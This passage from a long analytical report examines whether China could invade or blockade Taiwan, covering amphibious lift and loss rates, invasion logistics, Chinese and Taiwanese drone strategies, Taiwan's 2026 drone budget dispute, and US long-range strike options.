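These methods depend on one another. Landing craft can bring trucks and heavier armour once the first wave has reached the beach, but Pettyjohn and Campbell point out that ferries and piers would be easy targets until the PLA controls the beach and the ground around it. Dahm and Shugart add that a pier could deliver more vehicles than the few roads behind a beach can take.

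The best evidence of how these vessels and equipment would work together is an exercise in August 2025. *China Is Rehearsing More Than Amphibious Landings* (Wang, Bernardo and colleagues, 2026) used satellite images and ship-tracking data to follow it along about 360 km of coast, roughly the distance from Taipei to Kaohsiung in the south. Ferries, landing craft and a floating causeway operated at several sites, and vehicles steered around fish-farming rafts like those off western Taiwan. Reuters counted at least 330 vehicles on and near one beach. But the sea was calm and the forces were not under fire. A senior Taiwanese defence official told Reuters that such landing craft would be nearly impossible to use in an invasion because soldiers could hit them with shoulder-fired missiles, and suggested that China might be publicising the drills to demoralise Taiwan.

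Weather limits all of this. According to The Strategist, only April and October offer good conditions for crossing, and an average of six typhoons a year hit the strait. A 2010 Chinese source cited by Kennedy says most of the PLA's floating equipment for unloading heavy vehicles could work in waves of up to about 1.2 m. January waves in the strait reach more than twice that height. A storm wrecked one of the two artificial harbours in Normandy.

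### How losses compound

Landing a large army takes many crossings, so a loss rate that looks bearable on one day can defeat the whole operation. Suppose the ships start with room for L troops, make one trip a day, and lose a share p of their number on every loaded crossing, with everyone aboard. The survivors go back for another load, and China does not replace the ships that sink. Then

`troops landed after n days = L × (1 − p) × [1 − (1 − p)^n] / p`

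As n grows, the total approaches but never exceeds L × (1 − p) / p. The table applies this to a force of 300,000, first with the navy's 20,000 places and then with Shugart's 60,000.

| Ships lost per crossing | Days needed, 20,000 places | Days needed, 60,000 places | Troops lost at sea in landing 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15 | 5 | none |
| 1% | 17 | 6 | 3,000 |
| 2% | 19 | 6 | 6,000 |
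| 5% | 31 | 6 | 16,000 |
| 10% | never (stops at 180,000) | 8 | 33,000 |
| 15% | never (stops at 113,000) | 14 | 53,000 |

At a loss rate of 5 per cent, half of the smaller fleet is gone after two weeks. By day 31, with the whole of April past, it can land only about 4,000 troops a day. The landing can never reach 300,000 if the loss rate is above L / (L + 300,000), which is 6.25 per cent for the smaller fleet and almost 17 per cent for the larger one. Tripling the fleet therefore saves time and also nearly triples the loss rate the operation can survive.

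Militarnyi's *China Can Send 300 Thousand Troops to Taiwan Within 10 Days* reports an estimate that would require China to move 30,000 troops a day without losses. With losses of 5 per cent per crossing, the same fleet would need 15 days, and with losses above 9 per cent it would never land all 300,000.

The PLA seems to expect losses near the top of the table. Chung cites an estimate by its logistics research centre that maritime forces would lose about 15 per cent, air forces 10 per cent and ground forces 7 per cent, and that about 120,000 personnel would be injured. These percentages appear to cover the whole campaign. If the maritime losses were spread evenly over 15 crossings, they would be about 1 per cent per crossing, and the navy's ships could land the force in 17 days.

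The example is harsher than reality in one way, because China has thousands of merchant ships it could use to replace losses. If it could replace every ship it lost, a loss rate of 5 per cent would delay the smaller fleet by one day, from 15 days to 16. Ferries are much easier to replace than landing ships, trained crews or drowned battalions. The loss rate would also change over time. It would probably be highest in the first few days, when Taiwan still had most of its missiles, mines and drones and China depended most on its scarce landing ships.

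### The daily tonnage

Troops ashore need supplies from the first day. Chung cites estimates from the PLA's logistics research centre that a landing would require more than 30 million tonnes of materials, including 5.6 million tonnes of oil, as well as more than 8,000 ship voyages and a million truck journeys.

The Strategist treats the 30 million tonnes as cargo that could have to go ashore, which probably overstates how much would be landed. Chung puts one brigade's use of petrol and diesel in a landing at about 625 tonnes a day. At that rate, the army's six amphibious brigades would burn about 3,750 tonnes a day, and 5.6 million tonnes of oil would last them four years. A force ten times as large would still take about five months to use it. The research centre's total therefore probably includes a lot of fuel for aircraft, warships and trucks on the Chinese side.

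The smaller figure is still hard to deliver. Thirty million tonnes over 8,000 voyages averages 3,750 tonnes per voyage, so one average shipload would fuel all six brigades for a day. A tanker could carry that across the strait in a morning. Without a working port, though, the fuel has to come ashore by pipe or by road. Moving it by road would take 375 ten-tonne truckloads a day, with a truck leaving the beach about every four minutes, day and night. Ammunition and food would have to be unloaded as well.

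Aircraft could not take over from ships. FlightGlobal reports a calculation in which an American C-17 transport carries up to 36 tonnes. At that load, the brigades' fuel alone would require 104 flights a day into an airfield that China had captured and kept open. Chung found that at the end of 2017 the PLA's own transport aircraft could deliver fewer than two brigades of paratroopers at once.

By 2016, according to Chung, the PLA had stockpiled enough for a medium-sized campaign but not for one on this scale. The China Maritime Studies Institute, part of the US Naval War College, judged in 2022 that the PLA probably lacked the logistics for a large landing and a long war. Both judgements predate the barges and beach landings of 2025, which partly solve the problem of getting supplies over a beach but would not help much with a shortage of stocks.

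### The case for a light invasion

*Target Taiwan* (Goldstein, 2025), a paper for the think tank Defense Priorities, argues that these calculations assume the wrong kind of army, because Taiwan is mostly cities and mountains, where infantry matters more than tanks. In Goldstein's scenario, missiles, rocket artillery and drones would first wear down Taiwan's air defences. Aircraft could then fly perhaps several thousand strikes a day, and helicopters and transport aircraft would land thousands of soldiers on the first day to seize beaches, small ports and airstrips. Most of the infantry would follow in civilian vessels, including small boats, and heavy armour would come later. Goldstein thinks the invasion would probably succeed if the United States stayed out and China accepted heavy losses.

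This gets around the shortage of landing ships, and it changes the figures in the table above, because a missile that sinks a boat carrying 20 soldiers kills far fewer people than one that sinks a ferry. But the argument depends on surprise. Goldstein thinks China could cut Taiwan's warning to hours, and he rejects other analysts' estimates of two to four weeks or even a year. Wang and colleagues give him some support, since a build-up spread across small commercial ports would be hard to tell from ordinary trade.

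Goldstein says little about the weeks after the landing, on the grounds that conquest would almost certainly follow once the PLA had a foothold. That is the weakest step in the argument. Light troops need fewer supplies, but if 50,000 infantry used 20 kg each a day, they would still need 1,000 tonnes daily, or 500 trips by boats that carry two tonnes. Small boats can land an army much more easily than they can keep it supplied, and the war in Ukraine has shown how dangerous it is to move supplies near the front when the enemy has many drones.

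### China's drones

Sending firepower across the strait avoids these problems. CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) concluded that in an invasion at that time, China would be better placed to use drones than either Taiwan or the United States, because it already had a large, varied and fairly cheap fleet and would be fighting close to home. Goldstein cites reports of 2,300 civilian companies involved in making drones in China, which holds 70 to 80 per cent of the American market. These figures show industrial capacity, not how many weapons China has. Most commercial drones could not cross the strait, and Goldstein says it is unknown how many drones China could use to hunt Taiwan's mobile forces.

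The PLA has also turned retired J-6 fighters into pilotless aircraft, the J-6W, and reportedly keeps them in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan. The GJ-11, a jet-powered attack drone, is at the expensive end of China's range.

China can already reach Taiwan with missiles. Goldstein counts about 900 short-range ballistic missiles, which can fly up to 1,000 km, and probably far more cruise missiles. Drones would add quantity and time over the target. A drone with the Geran-2's endurance could cross the strait and have roughly ten hours left to circle, whereas Russia's drones spend much of that time reaching their targets in Ukraine. Russia has been launching about 6,000 drones a month at Ukraine. If China only matched that rate, it would be aiming them at an island about a seventeenth of Ukraine's size, with most of the military targets in its western third.

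Chinese strategists concluded from the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war that drones should destroy air defences first to clear the way for other aircraft. Joshua Arostegui, a specialist on Chinese land forces, describes in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point how the PLA hopes to do this. Cheap drones would drop to very low altitude as decoys, and when Taiwan's radars switched on to track them, the rest of the swarm would locate and jam the radars. Other drones would look for targets and check whether earlier strikes had worked.

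Decoys would let China send more targets for the same money. Global Taiwan Institute's *Shrinking the Strait* prices a Geran at $50,000 to $100,000, higher than most estimates, and a decoy at a fifth of that. For $1 million, China could send ten Gerans at the higher price, or five Gerans and 25 decoys. Taiwan would have to track all 30 and decide which to shoot at. An AIM-9 air-to-air missile costs several hundred thousand dollars, so using one on each would cost Taiwan many times what China had spent. Cheap interceptor drones like those Ukraine built would reduce Taiwan's cost, if it had enough of them.

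### Flights around Taiwan and Kinmen

China already uses drones near Taiwan in peacetime. CNAS noted in 2024 that Chinese drones frequently patrolled the East and South China Seas and, increasingly, the skies near Taiwan. The TB-001, which can stay up for many hours, has flown around the island. The *Sichuan*, the PLA's first Type 076 assault ship, could launch drones off Taiwan's east coast, which faces away from China. Its electromagnetic catapults can launch aircraft as heavy as the GJ-11.

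In August 2022, small civilian drones repeatedly flew over Kinmen, a Taiwanese-held island just off the Chinese coast. Taiwan hesitated to shoot because nobody could prove that the PLA had sent them. It then changed its rules so that troops could fire on such drones whoever owned them. Troops shot one down, and according to the Global Taiwan Institute the flights effectively stopped.

The institute sees Kinmen as a preview for Taiwan because it thinks drones are removing the protection that the strait's width has provided. Small drones are hard to detect and to tell apart, and each one costs less than stopping it. Ships can launch those with a short range. The institute points to the drones that have closed airports and flown over bases in Germany, Denmark and other European countries, probably from old tankers that Russia uses to evade sanctions. Chinese fishing boats or coastguard cutters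 could launch drones from outside Taiwan's territorial waters, which end about 22 km from the shore.

The argument is strongest on cost. China already sends crewed aircraft and warships towards Taiwan almost constantly, and each flight uses up engine life and training hours. Drones would let it keep up the pressure for less money. The European evidence is weaker. French commandos boarded one tanker, the *Boracay*, which had been near Denmark during a series of drone flights, but prosecutors investigated its captain for disobeying naval orders, not for launching drones. Distance now gives less protection from being watched, harassed and struck, but drones off Taiwan's coast help China land troops there only by tiring out the defenders before a war.

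### A blockade with drones

China could try to force Taiwan to give in without landing troops. War on the Rocks' *Logistics Interdiction for Taiwan Unification Campaigns* describes a blockade that would open with strikes on Taiwan's headquarters, communications and supply networks, and then on its warships and submarines. China's navy would take control of the surrounding sea, and ships and aircraft would then close the routes to the island for as long as China's leaders wanted. The leaders could then invade or call off the blockade.

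Drones suit the long second stage, which would otherwise wear out a navy's ships and crews. Long-endurance models could watch the approaches day and night, and one-way drones could hit cranes, fuel tanks and power stations. Swarms of cheaper drones, flown from ships to the east, could keep the air defences busy on every side.

Drone attacks on shipping would hurt Taiwan even if only a few ships turned back. FlightGlobal reports a calculation that Taiwan's 23 million people need about 39,000 tonnes of supplies daily, mostly fuel and food. Ships of the average size in the PLA's planning figures could deliver that in about ten voyages a day. If drones sank one or two merchant ships and damaged a fuel terminal, some owners would stop sending their ships. To get the same result by landing an army, China would have to send thousands of tonnes across the strait every day.

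A blockade still needs people, because a drone can follow a tanker, warn it or hit it, but can't board it to check its cargo. A country that wants to avoid sinking neutral ships has to board many ships. Coastguard cutters and warships would have to stay close to Taiwan for months, within reach of its missiles. A blockade also leaves Taiwan's government to decide whether to give in. Pettyjohn and Campbell note that invasion is the riskiest of China's options but the only one that assures it control of the island.

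### Robots for the last few kilometres

The PLA is trying to use machines for the most dangerous part of a landing. Arostegui describes plans for "unmanned vanguards", in which boats and undersea drones would find mines and blow them up ahead of the first wave. Drone helicopters that can fly in rough weather would relay signals to the vehicles behind.

Those vehicles belong to the Type-05 family, which skim across the water at 45 km/h, compared with 10 to 13 km/h for ordinary swimming armour. They cover 20 km, about the range of many small attack drones, in 27 minutes, while ordinary armour takes one and a half to two hours. The speed comes from a light aluminium hull. On land, armies bolt cages and extra armour onto their vehicles to survive drones, but that weight would make a Type-05 sit lower in the water and slow it down. A successor is on the way, apparently with a crewless turret and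 perhaps a system that shoots down incoming weapons, and China has already built a mine-clearing version.

Arostegui concludes that China has already fielded this system of fast vehicles and protective drones. His account supports that only for the vehicles, since much of what he says about swarms and vanguards concerns plans, research papers and hopes. Faster vehicles also do not ease the tonnage problem, because they carry soldiers and guns instead of supplies.

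Cargo drones could carry supplies, but supplying whole brigades would take an impractical number of them. One brigade's fuel, at 625 tonnes a day, would require 62,500 daily flights by the heavy drones that supply trenches in Ukraine, each carrying 10 kg, or more than 3,000 trips by a ground robot carrying 200 kg. If China built a much larger drone that could carry a tonne across the strait and make four round trips a day, six brigades would need about 940 of them for fuel alone. If Taiwan shot down 5 per cent on each round trip, the fleet would lose almost a fifth of its aircraft every day.

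The same drones would be more useful to a small force. Two thousand paratroopers holding an airfield might need 40 tonnes of ammunition, water and food a day, which is 40 flights. That weight is about 1 per cent of the fuel six brigades would burn, but it could keep the paratroopers fighting until a ship got through. Robotic vehicles could also carry loads from a pier to the front under fire, but they would still have to cross the strait in a ship and drive off it.

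### The shoreline costs more than the distance

In Boulding's model, military strength falls a little with every kilometre. That describes a drone crossing the strait better than it describes an army. If the strait were 100 km wider, a drone would burn a little more fuel, and a ferry travelling at 20 knots would take about five and a half hours longer to make a round trip, which it could still complete within a day. If there were a land border instead, China could send its trucks and tanks by road without ferries. Most of the army's cost comes from loading and unloading, whatever the width of the water, and almost all of the danger from Taiwanese ground forces comes during unloading.

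Because drones don't have to unload, the short distance across the strait makes it cheap for China to watch Taiwan, strike fixed targets, send decoys and keep up constant pressure. It also makes a blockade easier to sustain. It helps a landing too, because surviving ships can come back the next day, whereas American ships from San Diego would take nearly two weeks each way. But it does little to ease unloading on the beach, where thousands of tonnes have to move by truck and ramp each day.

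Weight explains much of the difference between striking Taiwan with drones and landing troops there. A thousand one-way drones with 50 kg warheads carry 50 tonnes of explosive, which can shut down a power grid if it hits the right places. The same weight of diesel would keep one brigade moving for about two hours.

A captured port would ease China's supply problem more than any new drone, because one ship a day could then deliver the fuel for all six brigades. According to Kennedy, the PLA would therefore target a port and an airfield early and rush in repair teams to clear whatever the defenders had wrecked. Taiwan may gain as much from keeping demolition charges ready in its harbours as from sinking ships on the way to them.

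## Could Taiwan's drones stop a landing?

For almost twenty years American analysts have urged Taiwan to focus its defence on the hours when an invading army is unloading. Their latest plan would fill the last 80 km of the strait with cheap drones. The plan is most convincing close to the beach, but it needs far more drones, missiles and trained crews than Taiwan has.

### From porcupine to Hellscape

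In 2008 William Murray, a professor at the US Naval War College, proposed a "porcupine strategy" for Taiwan. Chinese forces could easily find and destroy big, expensive weapons, so Murray wanted Taiwan to buy many small, mobile missile and rocket launchers that could be hidden and could survive a bombardment. Others developed the idea, and a CNAS study by Pettyjohn and Campbell builds on it.

A year later RAND, an American research institute, described four rings of defence around the island. Long-range anti-ship missiles would thin out the fleet, and minefields would slow the survivors. Mobile units with short-range missiles would then attack the landing craft on their way in, and troops on the shore would fight whoever landed. In 2014 another think tank, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, suggested that Taiwan drag out the war with guerrilla tactics at sea, using midget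 submarines, mines and fast missile boats.

Taiwan accepted much of this on paper in 2017, when Admiral Lee Hsi-min, then chief of the general staff, introduced a defence concept that aimed to stop China from taking and ruling the island, without trying to destroy all the attacking forces. Most of the money still went elsewhere. Taiwan is spending $16 billion on eight submarines, and in 2019 it moved to buy 66 F-16 fighters for $8.1 billion.

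Drones became part of the plan in June 2024, when Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said he would turn the strait into "an unmanned hellscape" if China invaded, to buy time for other forces to arrive. In February 2026, Pettyjohn and Campbell kept the name but proposed that Taiwan launch the drones. Unless American troops were already on the island, American drones would need a long range, so each would cost more and there would be fewer of them. Pettyjohn and Campbell also wanted a plan that could work if the United States stayed out.

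### The four layers

Their version keeps RAND's geography and adds tens of thousands of drones.

| Distance from shore | What China's ships are doing | What Taiwan would use |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 40 km | crossing in a large escorted fleet | long-range one-way drones, decoys, cruise missiles, sea and undersea drones |
| 40 to 5 km | stopping to launch landing craft and helicopters | mines that drones lay and replace, medium-range attack drones, missiles that circle and wait for aircraft |
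| 5 km to the shore | running for the beach | FPV drones, short-range missiles, guided rockets |
| The beach | unloading and clearing mines | small drones, anti-tank missiles, mines at the exits |

Taiwan's forces would hide until the fleet set out rather than try to stop the opening bombardment, which Pettyjohn and Campbell think would quickly overwhelm the island's missile defences. In the outer layer, they would attack any ships they found, because jamming would probably cut the links needed to pick out the valuable ones. They would need to know only the fleet's approximate position and heading.

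Drones could help stop a landing without sinking ships. A drone with a 50 to 100 kg warhead is unlikely to sink a warship, but it can wreck the radar or radio and leave the ship unable to carry out its mission (a "mission kill"). A ship that is out of action for even a few days misses several crossings. The attacks would also use up the escorts' interceptors, which are hard to replace at sea. Landing craft that got through would have to cross every layer of defence again on the way back to pick up more troops.

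### Why the cheap weapons are near the beach

Drones can be cheaper near the beach because they don't need long range or a satellite link. A soldier standing at sea level can see about 5 km, so an operator there can pick a target by eye. An FPV drone with that range costs a few hundred dollars. One Harpoon, the American anti-ship missile that Taiwan has ordered, costs about $1.4 million, the price of 2,800 FPVs at $500 each.

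Landing craft are also softer targets. They carry guns and shoulder-fired missiles at most, and have left the destroyers' air defences behind. A small warhead does more harm to an open boat full of soldiers than to a frigate. Because few beaches suit a large landing, Pettyjohn and Campbell expect the craft to come in waves of about 20. At 15 knots they would take almost 11 minutes to cover the last 5 km, though a hovercraft at 60 knots would need less than three.

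For the outer layer, Pettyjohn and Campbell want drones with a range of at least 300 km, so that crews can launch from many places, and sea drones that can travel 750 km. Only one Taiwanese sea drone, the Sea Shark 800, comes close, with a range of about 600 km. The cameras that guide many Ukrainian drones would probably not work well over open water, so Taiwan's drones would also need small radar seekers.

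Taiwan's ability to strike therefore also falls with distance, and it falls steeply for cheap weapons, which are plentiful at 5 km and much scarcer at 80 km. If Taiwan waits until its cheapest drones can reach the enemy, the enemy will be almost ashore.

### What one salvo would do

Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that 100 one-way drones of the Geran type and 50 Harpoons, fired together, would damage about ten ships. The calculation, in a note to their study, follows a method from RAND's 2009 report and multiplies the number launched by four guesses:

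`ships damaged = launched × works × gets through and hits × hits a new ship × disables it`

| Weapon | Launched | Works | Gets through and hits | Hits a ship not already hit | Disables or sinks it | Ships damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way drones | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Harpoons | 50 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 7.9 |

The Harpoon missiles do three-quarters of the damage but cost about $70 million, against $3.5 million for the drones at $35,000 each. On these figures, the drones cost $1.4 million per damaged ship and the Harpoons almost $9 million. Even at about $220,000 each, a price that would cover a good deal of extra equipment, the drones would match the Harpoons' cost per damaged ship.

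The least certain guess is that half the working drones get through. Ukraine stopped about 90 per cent of Russia's propeller drones for most of the war. If Chinese ships also stopped 90 per cent, 100 drones would damage half a ship on average, at a cost of $7 million per ship damaged. If they stopped more than about 92 per cent, the Harpoons would be the cheaper weapon. Ships at sea cannot copy Ukraine's wide network of sensors and interceptor crews, but they have powerful radars, and their crews can spend most of their time in the middle of the strait watching for attacks.

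The sum may also be too low. Pettyjohn and Campbell argue that drones and missiles work better together, because defenders who fire at the drones are less ready for the missiles. The calculation adds the two results, so it leaves out this benefit unless the guesses already include it.

China's navy has more than 140 major warships, so one salvo would damage about 7 per cent of them. The table shows how many salvos larger losses would take. The last two rows use the range of Chinese ship losses in the CSIS wargames that Taiwan survived.

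| Ships to damage | Mixed salvos | Harpoons used | Drones needed without any missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 (a quarter of 140) | 4 | 200 | 1,400 |
| 70 (half) | 7 | 350 | 2,800 |
| 113 | 11 | 550 | about 4,500 |
| 138 | 14 | 700 | about 5,500 |

In 2020 the United States approved selling Taiwan 400 Harpoons and 100 launchers, enough for eight salvos if none are lost on the ground. Taiwan makes its own Hsiung Feng missiles, and in 2025 it was reportedly buying 232 more. Those 232 would add four salvos if they performed as well as Harpoons.

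Landing ships and ferries matter as well as warships because they carry the army. Suppose the fleet had 160 ships of all kinds and one salvo a day disabled a sixteenth of those still sailing. If China had only the navy's ships, with room for 20,000 troops, eight days of salvos would lengthen a landing of 300,000 troops from 15 days to 23. With room for 60,000, including on civilian ships, the landing would take seven days instead of five. The outer layer alone therefore delays the invasion but doesn't stop it. Stopping it depends on the inner layers, for which Pettyjohn and Campbell give no such estimate.

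### Production, parts and training

Taiwan can build an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, according to a June 2025 study cited by Pettyjohn and Campbell from DSET, a research institute funded by Taiwan's government. The government aims to reach 180,000 a year by 2028, which would require output to grow about 2.6-fold every year from 10,000 in 2025. The industry's value grew by nearly 80 per cent from 2023 to 2024. If output grew at that pace, it would reach about 58,000 in 2028, a third of the target. In mid-2025 Ukraine was making 200,000 drones a month, enough to match Taiwan's yearly output in under two days.

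The estimate may already be out of date. In August 2026 the news site Domino Theory reported that Taiwan's drone industry had grown rapidly in recent months because of exports to Europe and the Middle East. Exports keep factories and engineers busy between military orders, although the drones leave the island. Small drones are also unsuitable for the outer layer, which needs something closer to a Geran.

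Orders have grown faster than output. In July 2025, a tender was under way for just over 3,000 drones, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The government's six-year industry plan covers about 100,000, including 48,750 for defence, according to Joe O'Connor of the Taiwan Security Monitor, a research project at George Mason University. AsiaOne's *Taiwan president pushes $8b military drone bill ahead of crucial vote* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the government wanted to buy about 210,000 military drones. It asked for $6.6 billion, or about $31,000 per drone, roughly what Russia pays to build a Geran-2.

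Avoiding Chinese parts keeps the price of Taiwan's drones up. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said in March 2026 that the government aimed to have a "non-red" supply chain by 2027, according to the Taipei Times. Taiwanese and Polish industry groups agreed in December 2025 to build one together. It is also difficult to get Taiwanese and Western firms to produce finished military drones jointly, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

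Crews are as much of a problem as factories. The defence ministry has opened a drone training centre in Tainan, but Pettyjohn and Campbell found that it mostly teaches soldiers to operate small models. In public documents, the armed forces describe drones mainly as a way to find targets, and as strike weapons only at short range against troops and vehicles. The army has since fired its first Altius-600M drones, American weapons whose sale Washington announced in 2024, O’Connor reports, but coordinating drones, mines and missiles under jamming would be much harder.

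### The budget fight of 2026

President Lai Ching-te proposed a special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion, including about NT$300 billion for weapons made in Taiwan. But the opposition Kuomintang (KMT) and Taiwan People's Party control the legislature, which in May 2026 approved NT$780 billion for American arms only and nothing for the plan to expand drone production, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan passes U.S. arms bill with spending ceiling of US$24.8 billion*.

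| 2026 | Decision | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Legislature funds American arms only | NT$780 billion ($24.8 billion) |
| 18 June | Cabinet proposes a special budget for drones made in Taiwan | NT$210 billion ($6.6 billion) over six years |
| August | Legislature passes the overdue 2026 budget, with its drone money intact | NT$63.4 billion ($2 billion) |
| 27 August | Legislature rejects the Cabinet's drone budget and passes the opposition's act | NT$240 billion ($7.56 billion) over six years |
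| 3 September | Cabinet requests more for drones and air defence | NT$145.7 billion ($4.6 billion) |

The June proposal was meant to replace the money lost in May, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes US$6.6 billion special budget for domestic drones* (2026). The opposition's act offers more in total, but the government is to set aside the money from its ordinary budget at NT$40 billion a year, and lawmakers can approve more, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap* (2026). The KMT said that buying in stages would keep the drones from being outdated on delivery. In a late compromise, the opposition added the coastal attack drones, coastal reconnaissance drones and small explosive boats that the ministry had asked for.

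The KMT has a point that drones can quickly become obsolete. Cathy Fang, an analyst at DSET, said in Focus Taiwan's *New drone act could slow Taiwan military procurement* (2026) that drone technology can change every three to six weeks in programmes like Ukraine's. But Fang saw this as a reason against annual budgets, because a one-year delay would mean missing roughly eight to 17 rounds of improvement. The ministry could buy successive batches under a multi-year budget without waiting for a new vote each time.

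Taiwan's recent record supports Fang's argument. The legislature passed the 2026 budget more than eight months after the legal deadline of the end of November 2025, Focus Taiwan reported. The KMT threatened to cut the budget's drone money by 70 per cent, then decided not to. The annual NT$40 billion may also be too small, because the act covers testing sites and industrial development as well as weapons. Defence minister Wellington Koo warned that it would probably not cover everything, Focus Taiwan reported. The September request, which P and Sankar describe in *Taiwan proposes USD4.6 billion addition to defence budget*, would help, but it also needs the legislature's approval.

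### Would the army and the voters accept it?

In an article for the Modern War Institute, Wes Hutto, who teaches strategy at a US Air Force school, calls the plan operationally brilliant but politically unrealistic. Hutto argues that armed forces buy fighters and destroyers partly to show that they belong to a sovereign state, and that Taiwan has a stronger reason than most to do this because most countries do not recognise it. Taiwan has several hundred fighters but fewer than 50 large long-endurance drones, even counting one-way attack types. Hutto thinks that perhaps only the complete loss of American protection would change what Taiwan buys, and by then it might be too late.

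Pettyjohn and Campbell's follow-up article, *Hellscape Taiwan* (2026), offers a partial reply, arguing that drones are cheap enough to leave money for traditional weapons, so the generals need not give up their jets. The prices support this, since the 66 F-16s cost more than the whole six-year drone act. They also support Hutto's point that the armed forces had been willing to spend little on drones.

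Hutto's other objections concern the public. The two main parties disagree about whether China is a threat at all, and Taiwan lived under martial law within living memory, so voters may not want to turn the island into an armed camp. Ukraine's ruined cities do not make the idea more appealing. Hutto also cites survey research from 2024 in which people who distrusted Taiwan's military were less willing to defend the island, especially if they also doubted that American troops would come. A strategy designed for fighting alone might therefore make people less willing to fight.

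The survey only weakly supports that fear. It found an association between confidence and willingness, but Hutto concedes that this does not prove a shift to drones would lower either. A visible stock of working weapons might raise confidence. The August vote is also partial evidence against the claim that the parties are too divided to act. It split along party lines, but both sides had proposed spending more than NT$200 billion on drones and disagreed mainly about who would control the money.

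Hutto concludes that Taiwan still needs a clear American commitment, with or without drones. Pettyjohn and Campbell wrote their plan in case that commitment fails. If Hutto is right that Taiwan will not change until it has been abandoned, the plan will not be in place when Taiwan needs it.

### Launchers under bombardment

Every drone and missile in the plan has to survive the first days of the war. China would probably begin with thousands of missile and air strikes, and could then send at least 100 fighter sorties over Taiwan every two hours to hunt for launchers. If half of Taiwan's 400 Harpoons were lost before they were fired, the rest would be enough for four salvos instead of eight, and Taiwan would need 700 Harpoons to damage 70 ships.

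Small launchers are hard to find. Pettyjohn and Campbell want Taiwan to add camouflage, decoys and launchers that soldiers can fire remotely. Mobile air defences would keep their radars off most of the time and turn them on to protect a launch. Chinese pilots who could not tell where the next missile would come from would have to fly in larger groups and spend less time over the island, which would make a single truck much harder to catch.

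Taiwan has few weapons for this job. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect its Patriot and Tien Kung missile batteries to be among the first losses, because they cannot move quickly. The United States signed a contract in November 2025 for three more mobile NASAMS systems, but delivery is due in February 2031. Taiwan has none of the circling missiles that would protect the minelaying drones. Interceptor drones at about $15,000 each could fill part of the gap against Chinese drones and helicopters, but they would not stop a fighter jet.

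An FPV crew with a 5 km range must be near the beach that China chooses. Taiwan can station crews at each of the likely beaches in advance, but China knows which beaches those are and would bombard them before landing.

### Jamming and decoys

China would jam satellite navigation and radio links across the strait. Taiwan could use the cheap Ukrainian software that holds a drone on a chosen target for the last few kilometres. In the outer layer, the drones would have to find ships on their own, which is still largely unproven. The open sea has no landmarks for navigation software to steer by, so Pettyjohn and Campbell think developers might have to train the software on artificial images.

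A weapon that attacks any ship is also easy to divert with decoys. China is likely to mix its transports with escorts, supply ships and boats of its maritime militia, fishing and merchant vessels under military direction. Some of these would carry radar reflectors and devices that emit false heat and radio signals. If 40 of 160 ships carried troops and hits were spread evenly across the fleet, ten hits would disable two or three transports. Adding 160 militia boats would cut that to one or two, at little cost to China.

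Pettyjohn and Campbell accept this waste so that the drones don't have to depend on communications. A hit on a decoy may still use up an interceptor or break up a formation, and in the last 5 km the defenders can see which craft carry soldiers. This approach makes sense only if Taiwan has drones to spare, which depends on production. In the November 2026 essay *De l'Ukraine au détroit de Taïwan*, Fang argues that drones should work alongside missiles and artillery, finding targets and correcting fire, because Taiwan has limited stocks and may have to fight for a long time.

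### Stocks under a blockade

If China cut off the island, Taiwan would have to fight largely with the flying and sea drones it already had. Even if it reached its target of 180,000 flying drones a year, it would make 15,000 a month, and only while its factories had power, batteries and motors.

Pettyjohn and Campbell say their concept is meant for a full-scale invasion, not for a blockade or the smaller pressure that Taiwan faces every week. China could also blockade the island for a month and then land, when fuel would be short and the drone crews would have spent weeks in hiding. Drone batteries lose charge in storage, and crews would need electricity to recharge them.

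A large stock of drones would ease the shortage but become outdated quickly, because drone designs change so often. Taiwan could partly solve this by stockpiling things that change slowly, such as mines, explosives, motors and batteries, and leaving software and radios until last. It could then update its drones during a blockade without importing anything, if it had already bought enough parts and trained enough technicians. Annual budget votes make it harder to plan such steady buying.

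## Can the United States still bring force to bear across the Pacific?

If Taiwan cannot hold out alone, it needs American forces that start 640 km away on Okinawa, 2,750 km away on Guam, or across the Pacific. They can attack from long range with expensive, scarce weapons, or from bases near Taiwan that Chinese missiles and drones can reach. Cheap drones make fighting from nearby bases less expensive but more dangerous. The war with Iran is the best recent evidence of how a distant power copes. The United States kept up its attacks while Iran was hitting its bases, but it used up missiles that will take years to replace.

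### Expensive range or exposed bases

In 2024 CNAS ran a tabletop exercise on how each side could use drones in a war over Taiwan. CNAS concluded that geography puts the United States at a serious disadvantage, because American drones there need long range and endurance and will therefore always cost more than those in Ukraine. The table compares the range of several weapons with the distance to Taipei.

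| Weapon | Range | Price | From Okinawa? | From Guam? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small American FPV drone | about 32 km | up to $3,300 | no | no |
| LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed | about 800 km | $35,000 | yes | no |
| Tomahawk and JASSM-ER cruise missiles | 800–1,600 km | $2.6 million (JASSM) | yes | no |
| FP-1, a Ukrainian one-way drone | 1,600 km | no figure | yes | no |
| FP-5 Flamingo, a Ukrainian cruise missile | 3,000 km | no figure | yes | yes |

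The American ranges and the LUCAS and JASSM prices come from two CSIS publications, *Last Rounds?*, a study of the missiles used against Iran, and *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*. The Ukrainian figures come from Hammes's *We Can't Buy Our Way Out* (2025), a paper for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The FPV price is an average. The Pentagon plans to spend $1 billion over two years on more than 300,000 small attack drones, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (2025).

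LUCAS is the only cheap American weapon in the table that can reach Taiwan from an American base, and only from Okinawa. Each one carries 18 kg of explosive, so it takes 25 to match one JASSM, a stealthy air-launched missile. Those 25 cost $875,000, a third of the price of one JASSM. LUCAS is therefore cheaper per kilogram delivered only if it gets through more than a third as often as JASSM. If China stopped 90 per cent of them, as Ukraine did with Russia's propeller drones for most of the war, and every JASSM arrived, LUCAS would cost more than three times as much per kilogram delivered.

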